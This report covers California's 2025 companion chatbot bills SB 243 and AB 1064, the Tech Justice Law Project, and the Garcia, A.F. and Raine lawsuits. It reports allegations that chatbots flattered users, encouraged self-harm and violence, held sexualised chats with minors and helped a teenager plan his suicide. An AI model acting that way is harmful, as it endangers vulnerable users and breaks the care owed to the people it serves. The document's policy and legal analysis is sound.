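# The Tech Justice Law Project and California's 2025 companion chatbot bills, SB 243 and AB 1064

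## The Tech Justice Law Project and the lawsuits behind the bills

In 2025, the California legislature passed SB 243 and AB 1064 to regulate companion chatbots, AI systems that people can talk to as they would to a friend or partner. On October 13, 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, which relies on disclosure and a procedure for users at risk of suicide. He vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept chatbots capable of certain harms away from children. The Tech Justice Law Project (TJLP), a small legal advocacy group, sponsored neither bill. Its role in the dispute comes mainly from three lawsuits against the companies behind Character.AI and ChatGPT, in which its lawyers represent the families. Legislators and their staff cited these lawsuits when they explained why California needed a law.

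### The organisation

Meetali Jain started TJLP in 2023, according to the Integrity Institute's profile *Meetali Jain*. She began her career representing people detained on terrorism charges after September 11, some of them at Guantánamo Bay. From 2017 she worked on disinformation and technology policy, first at the campaign group Avaaz and then at Reset Tech. TJLP is now called Tech Justice Law, and its *Meet Our Team* page lists seven people, including a communications consultant and a legal fellow who left law school in May 2026. In each of the three chatbot cases below, it shares the work with at least one other plaintiffs' firm.

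Little information about TJLP's funding is public. The Tech Justice Law Project's undated fundraising page, *Donate Now*, describes the project as a legal initiative of Campaign for Accountability, a nonprofit watchdog. Grantable's *Campaign for Accountability Inc*, a profile built from tax filings, lists $4.4 million in grants to the watchdog between 2020 and 2024, with the New Venture Fund, the Open Society Institute and the Omidyar Network Fund as the largest donors. These grants are weak evidence of who funds TJLP, because three of the five years came before TJLP existed and some of the money went to another of the watchdog's programmes.

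The Tech Justice Law Project's *Protecting Our Rights in a Digital Age* sets out a plan to bring litigators and reform advocates together on cases, work with academics on ideas that could serve both courts and lawmakers, build a shared library of case materials, and train law students. Jain also advises the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, a separate group that backed AB 1064 in the spring of 2025.

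TJLP's closest partner, the Center for Humane Technology, supplies technical expertise to the lawsuits and believes they have changed legislation. Seven states introduced chatbot bills in 2025, and the Center's *Policy in Action* attributes the influx to publicity from cases like those against Character.AI. As a partner in the litigation, the Center has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the number of bills doesn't show what prompted them. The California committee papers are better evidence because they describe two of the cases directly.

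### What a companion chatbot is

A companion chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to produce fluent replies. It differs from other chatbots in how people use it. Replika and Character.AI market their chatbots as companions, and users pick or shape a character they can talk with for months. By mid-2025, Character.AI had more than 20 million users, who spent an average of about two hours a day on it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing that July. The analysis gives most weight to the danger of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they describe something harmful.

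SB 243, as it stood at that hearing, defined a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human traits and by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. It excluded bots that only do customer service. The April version of AB 1064, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1064* (2025) summarises, instead covered generative AI that is intended to meet social needs or that people will foreseeably use to meet them.

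A general assistant such as ChatGPT can count as a companion chatbot because neither bill's wording depends on how a company advertises its product. The committee's staff distinguished ChatGPT and Google's Gemini from apps sold as companions, citing a survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users in which only a small subset used it as one. But SB 243's test is based on what a product can do, so an assistant that answers warmly and can sustain a relationship across conversations could well meet it, even if nearly everyone uses it for homework and email. Under AB 1064, the question would have been whether its makers could foresee the social use, which became hard to deny once some users had reported using it that way.

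### The three lawsuits

Megan Garcia filed the first case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, on October 22, 2024 in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. The complaint alleges that chatbots drew him into a sexualised relationship and that no meaningful safeguard took effect when he wrote about suicide. It also alleges that the company recklessly designed a psychologically exploitative product and marketed it to children. The defendants include Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. TJLP and the Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm that specialises in suing social media companies, represent both of Sewell's parents, according to Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google,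 and Character AI co-founders*.

Google does not own Character.AI and has stressed that the two are separate companies. But it reportedly spent nearly $3 billion to rehire the founders, both former Google researchers, and to license their technology, according to Michigan Public (2024).

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the Florida case go forward. The defendants had argued that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output. TJLP's summary overstates the ruling by saying the judge concluded that this output lacks the human intent that speech requires. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* quotes her as "not prepared to hold" that such output is speech, which left the question open for a later stage. FIRE is a free speech organisation that thinks she got the issue wrong. Character.AI read the order much as FIRE did, saying in a statement carried by Futurism that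 the court was not yet ready to rule on all its arguments. The company also listed its safety features, including a separate model for users under 18.

The case did not reach a later stage. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and that the court dismissed the case but gave them 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the suit. On February 24, 2026, Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* still described the settlement as pending and reported that an Orlando law firm was claiming a share of the fees. No court has found that Character.AI caused Sewell's death.

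The Texas case, *A.F. v. Character Technologies*, followed on December 9, 2024, in the Marshall Division of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas. Two families sued, using initials to protect their children. They allege that chatbots encouraged one boy, J.F., to harm himself and presented violence against his parents as a reasonable response to limits on his screen time, and that the app exposed both children to sexual content. According to Tech Justice Law's *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals How Character.AI’s Inherently Dangerous Product Designs Harm Children* (2024), TJLP and the Social Media Victims Law Center again acted together, with the Center for Humane Technology as expert consultant. In April 2025 the court had a hearing scheduled on whether the dispute belonged in private arbitration. In September 2025, J.F.'s mother, A.F., told a US Senate subcommittee that the suit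 was still pending and described herself as the second person in the country to bring a product liability claim against an AI company (*Testimony of A.F*, 2025). The January 2026 agreement also covers this case, so the court made no finding on these allegations either.

*Raine v. OpenAI* differs from the other two cases in its defendant and its court. Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26, 2025 in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. Their son Adam, a 16-year-old from Orange County, had died by suicide in April. He first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. The complaint alleges that it became his confidant, validated his darkest thoughts and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI had rushed out the version he used, GPT-4o, despite clear safety problems. The Raines expect to show that the company's safety team objected to the release. Tech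 Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025) names Edelson PC and TJLP as the family's lawyers, with Jain as co-counsel. On the day of the filing, OpenAI published a post on safeguards it hoped to improve, including how ChatGPT blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services.

*Raine* is still open, and the coordination order from the Superior Court of California (2026) lists it with suits from San Diego, Alameda and Los Angeles. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request to coordinate 12 cases and paused them until a trial judge took over. Coordination lets one judge handle the shared questions before trial, without deciding the claims. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that there were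 about two dozen suits by July and that plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more. TJLP announced three more in October 2026. The families were still litigating in the San Francisco court when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* appeared on December 1, 2026.

The July 2025 analysis of SB 243 describes the Florida and Texas cases without naming them. *Raine* was filed when the bill was already close to its final votes, so it cannot explain why the bill existed, though it could have added urgency. That August, Senator Steve Padilla, SB 243's author, wrote to every member of the legislature about Adam's death.

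### The chatbot as a defective product

All three suits rely on product liability law, which covers injuries from defective products, such as cars with bad brakes. Under strict liability, the family must show that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the company was careless, as an ordinary negligence claim would require. The defect can be a missing warning or a design that is unsafe even when the product works as its maker planned. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raines argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

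On this theory, the fault lies in choices that engineers made before any conversation began: tuning for engagement, human-like characters, constant validation and weak safeguards. When TJLP announced the Texas suit, Jain said the risks are "literally built into the large language model". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported the Raine complaint's allegation that OpenAI already had technology that blocks users who ask for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. The allegation matters because a safer design that the company could easily have adopted is strong evidence that the one it sold was defective.

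The companies make two arguments in response, which a George Mason University slide presentation (2026) reproduces from the Florida case. First, they argue that a claim that words harmed a listener is a claim about speech, and that courts have dismissed similar suits over music, films and video games. Second, they argue that product liability covers goods, while Character.AI is a service that delivers intangible content. Conway accepted the product liability theory in part, for claims that arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas expressed in it. That distinction is hard to apply because a chatbot affects its users almost entirely through words.

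There is also a policy objection. The law professor John O. McGinnis, quoted by JURIST, argues that strict liability presumes courts know enough to weigh all its consequences, and that it could discourage AI systems that do more good than harm. The first argument is about courts, so it has less force against a legislature that writes specific duties, but the second still applies.

The litigation suggests several reasons why a group that makes this argument in court would also want design duties in a statute. A lawsuit starts after someone has been hurt, and it can end in a settlement that leaves the legal questions undecided, as the Florida and Texas cases did. A statute can impose a duty on every company at once, before anyone is hurt and without waiting for judges to agree on whether a chatbot is a product. It can also make later lawsuits easier. Both the Florida and Texas complaints plead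 negligence per se, a doctrine that lets a plaintiff use the breach of a safety law to show that the defendant fell short of its duty of care. A statute is more useful to such a plaintiff the more precisely it describes safe design. A law that requires only notices is less useful, since a company can post the notice and leave the design alone.

### How a California bill becomes law

A bill starts in one house of the legislature, the Senate (SB) or the Assembly (AB), and goes first to committees that specialise in its subject. Committee staff write a public analysis that explains the text and lists who supports and opposes it. Groups can also take a position in between, such as "support if amended", which means they will back the bill if legislators make stated changes. TJLP took that position on AB 1064 in April 2025. Authors often rewrite their bills at this stage, so a group's position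 on the April text is weak evidence of its view of the text that passes in September. Bills that cost the state money also go through an appropriations committee.

If the bill survives, the whole house votes on it, and the other house repeats the process. If the second house changes the text, the first must vote again to accept the changes. The Senate therefore voted on SB 243 twice. It first passed the bill 28 to 5. The bill then reached the Assembly's privacy committee on July 8, 2025, with the judiciary committee next. The Assembly passed it 59 to 1 on September 10, and the Senate approved the final version 33 to 3 the next day, according to *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. AB 1064 started in the Assembly, where its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chaired the privacy committee that heard both bills.

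The governor can then sign a bill, veto it, or let it become law without a signature. Legislators can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but they rarely try.

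## What SB 243 and AB 1064 required

Legislators rewrote SB 243 on September 4, 2025, and AB 1064 the next day, so most descriptions from that spring and summer don't match the texts that reached Newsom. SB 243 lost several of its stronger duties in the rewrite. AB 1064 began as a plan to regulate most AI that children use and ended as a single rule about companion chatbots.

### SB 243 as signed

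The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The bill defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California, regardless of the operator's size or location.

The September rewrite kept July's definition of a companion chatbot but exempted bots used only for customer service, business operations, productivity and analysis, internal research or technical help. It also exempted video game characters that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex. Smart speakers are exempt if they don't sustain a relationship across conversations and aren't likely to stir users' emotions.

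Under these conditions, the type of product doesn't determine whether it is exempt. A speaker that remembered its owner and chatted about her day could lose its exemption. People use ChatGPT for a lot of productivity work, but the productivity exemption covers only bots with no other use. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), a staff analysis of a proposed follow-up to SB 243, lists ChatGPT and Gemini among the general-purpose models that can be companion chatbots.

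**Duties toward every user.** Operators must clearly tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. The Assembly's floor analysis, *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (California Legislature, 2025), places this notice at the start of the interaction, but the signed text doesn't specify when it must appear. An app that already makes it obvious on screen that the chatbot is AI arguably doesn't have to notify adults again. Operators must also warn all users, however they access the platform, that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

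The self-harm protocol also covers users of every age. An operator may not let its chatbot engage with users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website. Operators design the rest of the protocol themselves, and they don't have to end the conversation, bring in a human or contact a parent. It is unclear how well a protocol has to work, because the duty is to maintain one, and a sensible protocol could still fail in a particular conversation.

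An operator that knows a user is a minor has three more duties. It must tell the user that the chatbot is AI, even if no one would be misled. By default, it must also remind the user at least every three hours of a continuing conversation that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Finally, it must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. This last duty doesn't cover written sexual role-play unless the chatbot directly tells the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

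SB 243 does not require operators to verify users' ages, or even ask for them, although some accounts report that it requires age verification. One likely source of the confusion is AB 1043, a law on age verification for app stores that Newsom signed the same day, as the National Law Review noted. Another is cautious legal advice, such as Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243*, which reads "knowledge" to include what a company reasonably should be aware of and recommends age verification at registration for chatbots open to minors.

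That reading is hard to get from the text, which uses only the word "knows". The May version of AB 1064 used "knows, or reasonably should know" in a rule about photographs of children's faces, so legislators had the wider wording available that same session. Legislative staff have since disagreed about how clear "knows" is. SB 300 would replace it with "actual knowledge". The Assembly committee's analysis calls this a clarification, while the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) describes it as a change in the threshold.

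The Senate committee's analysis describes a state law that requires an app's developer to request an age signal from the app store or operating system when someone downloads and opens the app. A developer that receives the signal is treated as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if it deliberately ignores the signal. This may settle whether developers know the ages of many users, but a teenager who uses only a chatbot's website might never generate a signal.

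From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year to the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the state's public health department. Each report must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year, so the first will cover 2026. It must also describe the operator's protocols for responding to suicidal users and for keeping the chatbot from discussing suicide with them. Reports may not include personal information, and the office must post the data online.

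SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation but doesn't define the phrase. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) says developers will have to decide which remarks count as suicidal ideation. It also warns that detection may require companies to analyse and keep very sensitive conversations, which could conflict with their privacy obligations.

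SB 243 creates a private right of action but gives no public authority the power to enforce the law. A person who suffers "injury in fact" because of a violation can sue for a court order, attorney's fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. These remedies add to those under other laws, so people can still bring product liability suits like the Raines'.

### What changed on September 4

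The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) describes the July 3 version of the bill. The table compares that version with the law Newsom signed.

| Provision | July 3 version | Signed law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | All users, at the start of every interaction | Known minors, and anyone whom the chatbot would mislead | Narrowed |
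| Three-hour reminders | All users | Known minors, with a prompt to take a break | Narrowed |
| Unpredictable rewards and pressure to use the chatbot more | Reasonable steps to prevent them | No rule | Removed |
| Self-harm protocol | Must address users' suicidal statements | Must also prevent suicide and self-harm content | Strengthened |
| Annual report | Counts of suicidal ideation by users and of chatbots raising suicide | Count of crisis referrals, with a description of protocols, from July 2027 | Narrowed and delayed |
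| Third-party audits | Regular audits with a public summary | No rule | Removed |
| Sexual content | No rule | Reasonable measures for known minors | Added |
| Exemptions | Customer service bots | Also business tools, some game characters and some smart speakers | Widened |
| Private lawsuits | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation | The same | Kept |

The Senate's floor analysis of the final text concluded that the amendments "significantly narrow the requirements". That is fair overall, but the signed version's self-harm protocol is stronger than July's in one respect, because it covers what the chatbot produces as well as what users say. Chatbot output is what the families in *Garcia* and *Raine* complain about.

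The rule on rewards was the bill's clearest limit on design, and nothing in the signed law replaces it. Rewards that arrive at unpredictable intervals keep people coming back much as slot machines do. The rule also covered "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". This very broad wording could have applied to the "I miss you" messages that, according to the Assembly's floor analysis, some chatbots send to users who go quiet, or to a language tutor that suggests another lesson.

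The July version of SB 243 would have required companies to report how often a chatbot brought up suicide itself. The signed law dropped that requirement, so the public may not learn the figure. The count of referrals is harder to interpret, because a low number could mean that few users were in distress or that the company's software failed to detect those who were.

For minors, the biggest change was to the reminders. CalMatters' record of the bill's versions shows that SB 243 began as a bill about minors and was amended before the summer to cover users of all ages. Under the July text, a 15-year-old would have received the reminders even if the operator did not know his age, because every user would have received them. The September text required the reminders only for users the operator knew were minors, and it did not require operators to find out users' ages.

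### AB 1064 from April to September

The April version of AB 1064 would have created a board to regulate AI products that children use or that affect them. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the nine-member board would have had until January 1, 2028 to write its rules. It would have sorted products into four tiers (prohibited, high, moderate and low risk) by weighing foreseeable harm against expected benefit. This approach was modeled on the EU AI Act, which bans some systems, puts heavy duties on high-risk ones and leaves the rest with light duties or none.

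The prohibited tier included any companion chatbot that could foreseeably attempt therapy with a child, cause a harmful emotional attachment or manipulate the child into harmful behaviour. Software that graded pupils or aimed advertising at children would have been high-risk, and its developers would have had to assess it before and after release. Developers would also have had to register their products, label them, report incidents and submit to independent audits. TJLP took its "support if amended" position on this version.

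On May 23 the Assembly replaced the board, tiers, labels and audits in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1064* (2025) with a direct ban on making "covered products" intended for children. Covered products included companion chatbots that could foreseeably cause the three harms from April's prohibited tier. They also included AI that gave children social scores, assessed their emotions outside medical settings, scraped pictures of their faces without parental consent, or collected their biometric data for most purposes. Makers of covered products intended for adults only had to take reasonable steps to keep children away from them, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The bill also restricted the use of children's personal information to train these systems.

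The September 5 amendments removed everything from the bill except its provisions on companion chatbots. The Senate's floor analysis lists the training restrictions and whistleblower protections among the provisions removed. But the amendments may also have extended the bill to more chatbots. According to an earlier Senate analysis, the late August version applied only to chatbots that maintained a persona offering companionship or claimed to provide therapy. The developer of a general assistant could have argued that its product did neither. The September definition did not include that condition.

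AB 1064 instead would have applied only to a chatbot that remembered past conversations or preferences to personalise the exchange, asked unprompted questions about emotions, and sustained a dialogue about personal matters. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the Assembly's analysis of the vetoed bill, traces this wording to a New York law and concludes that it covered the version of ChatGPT that Adam Raine used. SB 243 is broader on this point because it could cover a chatbot that never asked unprompted questions about emotions.

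The final bill also opened with findings that name *Garcia* and *Raine*, two of TJLP's cases, and attribute the harm to companies' design choices, which is the product liability argument made in the lawsuits. This is good evidence that legislators drew on the cases, though it doesn't establish who drafted the findings.

AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025) reproduces the text that went to Newsom. An operator could not make a companion chatbot available to anyone under 18 in California unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of any of the following:

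- encouraging the child toward self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drugs, alcohol or disordered eating;
- offering therapy without a qualified professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help from a professional or suitable adult;
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law, including by creating child sexual abuse material;
- having erotic or sexually explicit interactions with the child;
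- putting validation of the user's beliefs or wishes ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety;
- optimising engagement at the expense of the safeguards above.

Under this test an operator could break the law before any child came to harm. How strict the test would have been depends on how "foreseeably" is read. Language models don't give the same answer every time, and their makers can predict that safeguards will sometimes fail. If every predictable failure counts, it is hard to see how a general-purpose chatbot could pass. An industry coalition gave the example of ordinary weight-loss tips, which a child with an eating disorder might take as encouragement. Assembly staff answered that the bill was narrow because it had a closed list of harms, but limiting the list doesn't make it easier to show that a chatbot is incapable of everything on it. A court might have read "foreseeably"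 more generously, to excuse rare failures of a well-tested product, but Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court had to decide.

Until January 1, 2027, the bill's ban would have applied only if the operator had actual knowledge that the user was a child. After that date, the operator would have had to treat a user as a child unless it had reasonably determined otherwise. The bill didn't prescribe a method, but an operator whose chatbot failed the safety test would have needed some way to estimate users' ages.

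The final version of AB 1064 had heavier remedies than SB 243. The Attorney General could have sought $25,000 per violation, a court order and attorney's fees. A child who suffered actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, could have sued for actual and punitive damages, attorney's fees, a court order and any other relief the court thought proper. The bill did not guarantee private plaintiffs a minimum award like SB 243's $1,000, so a family would have had to prove the value of its loss.

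### One conversation under three texts

Suppose a 15-year-old in California uses a companion chatbot that meets both bills' definitions. He has never given his age, and the operator has no other information indicating that he is a minor. He chats for seven hours without stopping and expresses suicidal thoughts during the conversation.

Under the July version of SB 243, his age would not have mattered. The operator would have had to tell him at the start of his seven-hour session, and again by the third and sixth hours, that the chatbot was AI. It would have had to refer him to a crisis service and include his suicidal statements in its annual count. It would also have had to take reasonable steps against features that encouraged him to keep chatting.

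Under the signed version, he still gets the crisis referral, which the operator must count in its report, and the general warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. The operator has to tell him that the chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human. It doesn't have to send him any reminders, because it doesn't know that he is a minor. If it did know, it would have to remind him to take a break by the third and sixth hours, tell him that the chatbot is AI, and apply the measures against sexual content.

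The final AB 1064 would not have protected him before 2027, because the operator lacked actual knowledge of his age. From January 1, 2027, the operator could not have offered him the chatbot unless it had reasonably determined that he was an adult or the chatbot could pass the safety test. If the chatbot passed, AB 1064 would not have required a time limit, reminder or crisis referral for him. Those would have come from SB 243, which would have applied alongside it.

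Suppose the operator knows he is 15 but sends neither reminder, and he can show that this injured him. If each missed reminder is one violation, his minimum statutory damages under the signed SB 243 are 2 × $1,000 = $2,000, plus reasonable attorney's fees. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) also describes the clause as a choice between the minimum and actual damages. So if his actual damages were $50,000, he would recover $50,000, not $52,000. If the operator did not know his age, he would recover nothing for the missing reminders, because it had no duty to send them.

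The statute doesn't define "violation", and a court could count the whole session as one violation, which would halve the minimum to $1,000. TechNet, an industry group, objected that a glitch in a single three-hour notice could expose a company to a lawsuit. The injury requirement limits that risk, because a user who missed a reminder but suffered no harm has no claim. That requirement is also the hardest part of the boy's case, since he would have to connect his injury to two missing messages rather than to the seven hours of conversation around them.

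## What the Tech Justice Law Project did during the 2025 session

The record of TJLP's involvement in the 2025 session is limited to a line in an April committee analysis and a mention in a September press release, both about AB 1064. Larger groups did most of the visible lobbying on the two bills, and several of them changed sides on SB 243 in the final week.

### TJLP's support for AB 1064

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis for the April 22 hearing with a summary of positions, which listed TJLP and another advocacy group, Oakland Privacy, as "support if amended." The register of positions at the end of the analysis omits both groups, probably because it has headings only for support and opposition.

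The analysis doesn't list the amendments TJLP wanted. According to a CalMatters transcript, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author, told one hearing that her committee looks at letters sent through its online portal. TJLP may have listed them in such a letter, but no letter has been found, nor any record of TJLP testifying or advising on the drafting. TJLP may still have been active, since committee staff quote only a few groups on each side and drafting advice often stays private.

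In July, the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed six supporters of AB 1064, and TJLP was not one of them. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, sponsored the bill. Its September 8 press release, *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* (2025), names TJLP among more than two dozen organisations that backed the bill. The release also quotes a joint letter to senators but doesn't list the signatories.

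The official register for the Senate vote, which staff verified that same day, lists 23 supporters and again omits TJLP. But the register, in the California Senate Rules Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), also omits Tech Oversight California, whose director endorsed the bill in Common Sense's release. The register was evidently incomplete, so TJLP's absence is only weak evidence that it didn't support the bill. The press release is better evidence that TJLP supported the September bill, although it comes from a sponsor with an interest in showing a large coalition.

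Between April and September, legislators removed the bill's oversight board, risk tiers and audits. TJLP may have dropped its conditions because it won changes it wanted, or because it decided that a much smaller bill was still worth having.

Supporters then turned to Governor Newsom. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025) reported that nearly 70 organisations were urging him to sign the bill by September 22. It names only a few of them, and TJLP isn't one. It remains unknown whether TJLP signed a joint letter to Newsom.

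### SB 243 and Megan Garcia's testimony

No formal TJLP position on SB 243 has turned up. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did not list TJLP among the bill's supporters for the July 8 hearing. Tech Oversight California, a separate organisation with a similar name, criticised the bill, and its criticisms can be mistaken for TJLP's.

Megan Garcia, TJLP's client in the Florida lawsuit, testified for SB 243 at several hearings, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Her testimony isn't evidence of what TJLP thought of the bill, because clients can hold views that their lawyers don't share.

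After Newsom signed SB 243, Garcia thanked Padilla and said that companion chatbots would no longer be able to discuss suicide with children or vulnerable people. The law is weaker than that, since it requires operators only to maintain a protocol for preventing such content. Several child safety groups had withdrawn their support for the bill a month earlier.

### How the coalitions changed

These groups had supported SB 243 for months. Common Sense Media (2025) endorsed it in February, and Tech Oversight's *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill* called it "a meaningful baseline" after it passed the Senate. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, industry groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed it in the spring.

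After the September 4 amendments, the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics, Common Sense and the Tech Oversight Project (the parent of Tech Oversight California) withdrew their support, objecting that the amendments had weakened the bill too far. Lima-Strong (2025) obtained their letters for *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. The advocacy group Mothers Against Media Addiction also stopped supporting the bill.

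By contrast, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, came to accept SB 243, as did the Chamber of Progress, whose funders include Google, Apple and Amazon. Aodhan Downey of CCIA told Lima-Strong that SB 243 was "more of a reasonable and tailored approach" than AB 1064. TechNet, which counts Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among its members, said SB 243 had clearer rules but still opposed both bills. The American Innovators Network, a startup coalition led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator, asked Newsom to veto both.

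By September, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress were comparing SB 243 with AB 1064, which they liked much less. A company can prefer a burdensome law to a more burdensome one, so industry support doesn't prove that SB 243 had become ineffective.

Lima-Strong also collected the groups' lobbying disclosures for the first half of 2025:

| Group | Final position on SB 243 | Final position on AB 1064 | Lobbying, January to June 2025 |
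|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Accepted | Opposed | Nearly $200,000 |
| TechNet | Opposed | Opposed | Nearly $200,000 |
| CCIA | Accepted | Opposed | $60,000 |
| American Innovators Network | Opposed | Opposed | $40,000 |
| Common Sense Media | Withdrew support | Sponsored | Over $94,000 |
| Tech Oversight California | Withdrew support | Supported | $1,500 |

The four industry groups together spent just under $500,000, about five times as much as the two advocacy groups. These totals include lobbying on many other bills, so the amount spent on chatbots is unclear. They also end in June, before the amendments that decided what each bill would do. Bauer-Kahan said she had never seen an opponent hire new lobbyists at the last minute to fight her.

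In the three months before September 23, the American Innovators Network spent more than $50,000 on over 90 Facebook and Instagram ads about California politics. More than two dozen of them attacked AB 1064, and dozens more attacked another of Bauer-Kahan's AI bills. TechNet spent about $10,000 on more than a dozen ads against AB 1064, but Lima-Strong doesn't say over what period. The ads warned that teachers and students would lose useful tools, and said little about companionship or suicide. Newsom later gave a similar reason for vetoing AB 1064.

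Newsom's office helped shape SB 243 before it reached him. Two people briefed on the matter told Lima-Strong anonymously that legislators had consulted the office on the recent amendments. Padilla confirmed part of this on the record, saying he had been working "very collaboratively" with the governor's office. Neither account identifies which changes the office asked for, so no particular deletion can be attributed to Newsom. But because his staff had helped shape SB 243, he was more likely to sign it than AB 1064.

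### The votes and the veto

Both bills passed easily. The Senate approved AB 1064 by 31 votes to 6 on September 10, according to FastDemocracy's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act*. The next day, the Assembly accepted the Senate's changes by 60 votes to 8, and the Senate gave SB 243 its final approval, as Bloomberg Law's *Children Safety Restrictions on AI Chatbots Passed in California* (2025) reported. Padilla and Bauer-Kahan had backed each other's bills and hoped that Newsom would sign both. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also supported AB 1064.

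Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. In his veto message, printed in the California Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025), he called the harms "abhorrent" and endorsed the bill's goal, but objected that its restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI. He argued that teenagers need to learn how AI works and how to check its output for bias and misinformation, which they can't do if the law keeps them away from it. He promised to work with legislators on another bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243.

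The message says SB 243 requires operators to tell minors that they are talking to AI, remind them to take breaks and prevent sexually explicit material. It doesn't mention that these duties apply only when the operator knows the user is a minor, or that operators need only take reasonable measures to prevent the explicit material. Newsom was offering SB 243 as the protection children would have without AB 1064, so these omissions make his case look stronger than it was.

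Bauer-Kahan said she was "sorely disappointed to see Governor Newsom side with Big Tech" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*). TechNet thanked Newsom for protecting students' access to learning tools. No reaction from TJLP was found.

AB 1064 had passed with more than the two-thirds majorities needed to override the governor's veto. It won 60 votes in the Assembly, where an override takes 54, and 31 in the Senate, where it takes 27. But legislators who vote for a bill won't necessarily vote to override a veto of it. The Assembly struck the bill from its file on January 22, 2026, according to FastDemocracy.

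### The arguments over AB 1064

CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025), a September 19 letter on behalf of five business groups, objected mainly that the bill's definition of a companion chatbot might cover nearly every chatbot. CCIA argued that most chatbots remember earlier exchanges and will discuss personal matters if a user raises them. That left only the condition that the chatbot ask unprompted "emotion-based" questions, a term the bill didn't define. CCIA suggested that a chatbot might meet this condition by checking whether a user needed anything or by prompting a child to keep a journal about their feelings.

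The letter makes a good point about the undefined phrase, but other parts seem to address an earlier version of the bill. It warns that a technical support bot could fall under the law, although the final text exempted bots used only for technical assistance. It also quotes a rule for "developers", while the final bill regulated operators.

The letter's estimate of the cost to California is much weaker. It multiplies about $266 billion in state tax revenue by forecasts that AI will add between 1% and 15% to the economy, which gives a worst-case loss of $2.7 billion to $40 billion a year. This assumes that a bill about children's companion chatbots would make California miss the entire gain from AI.

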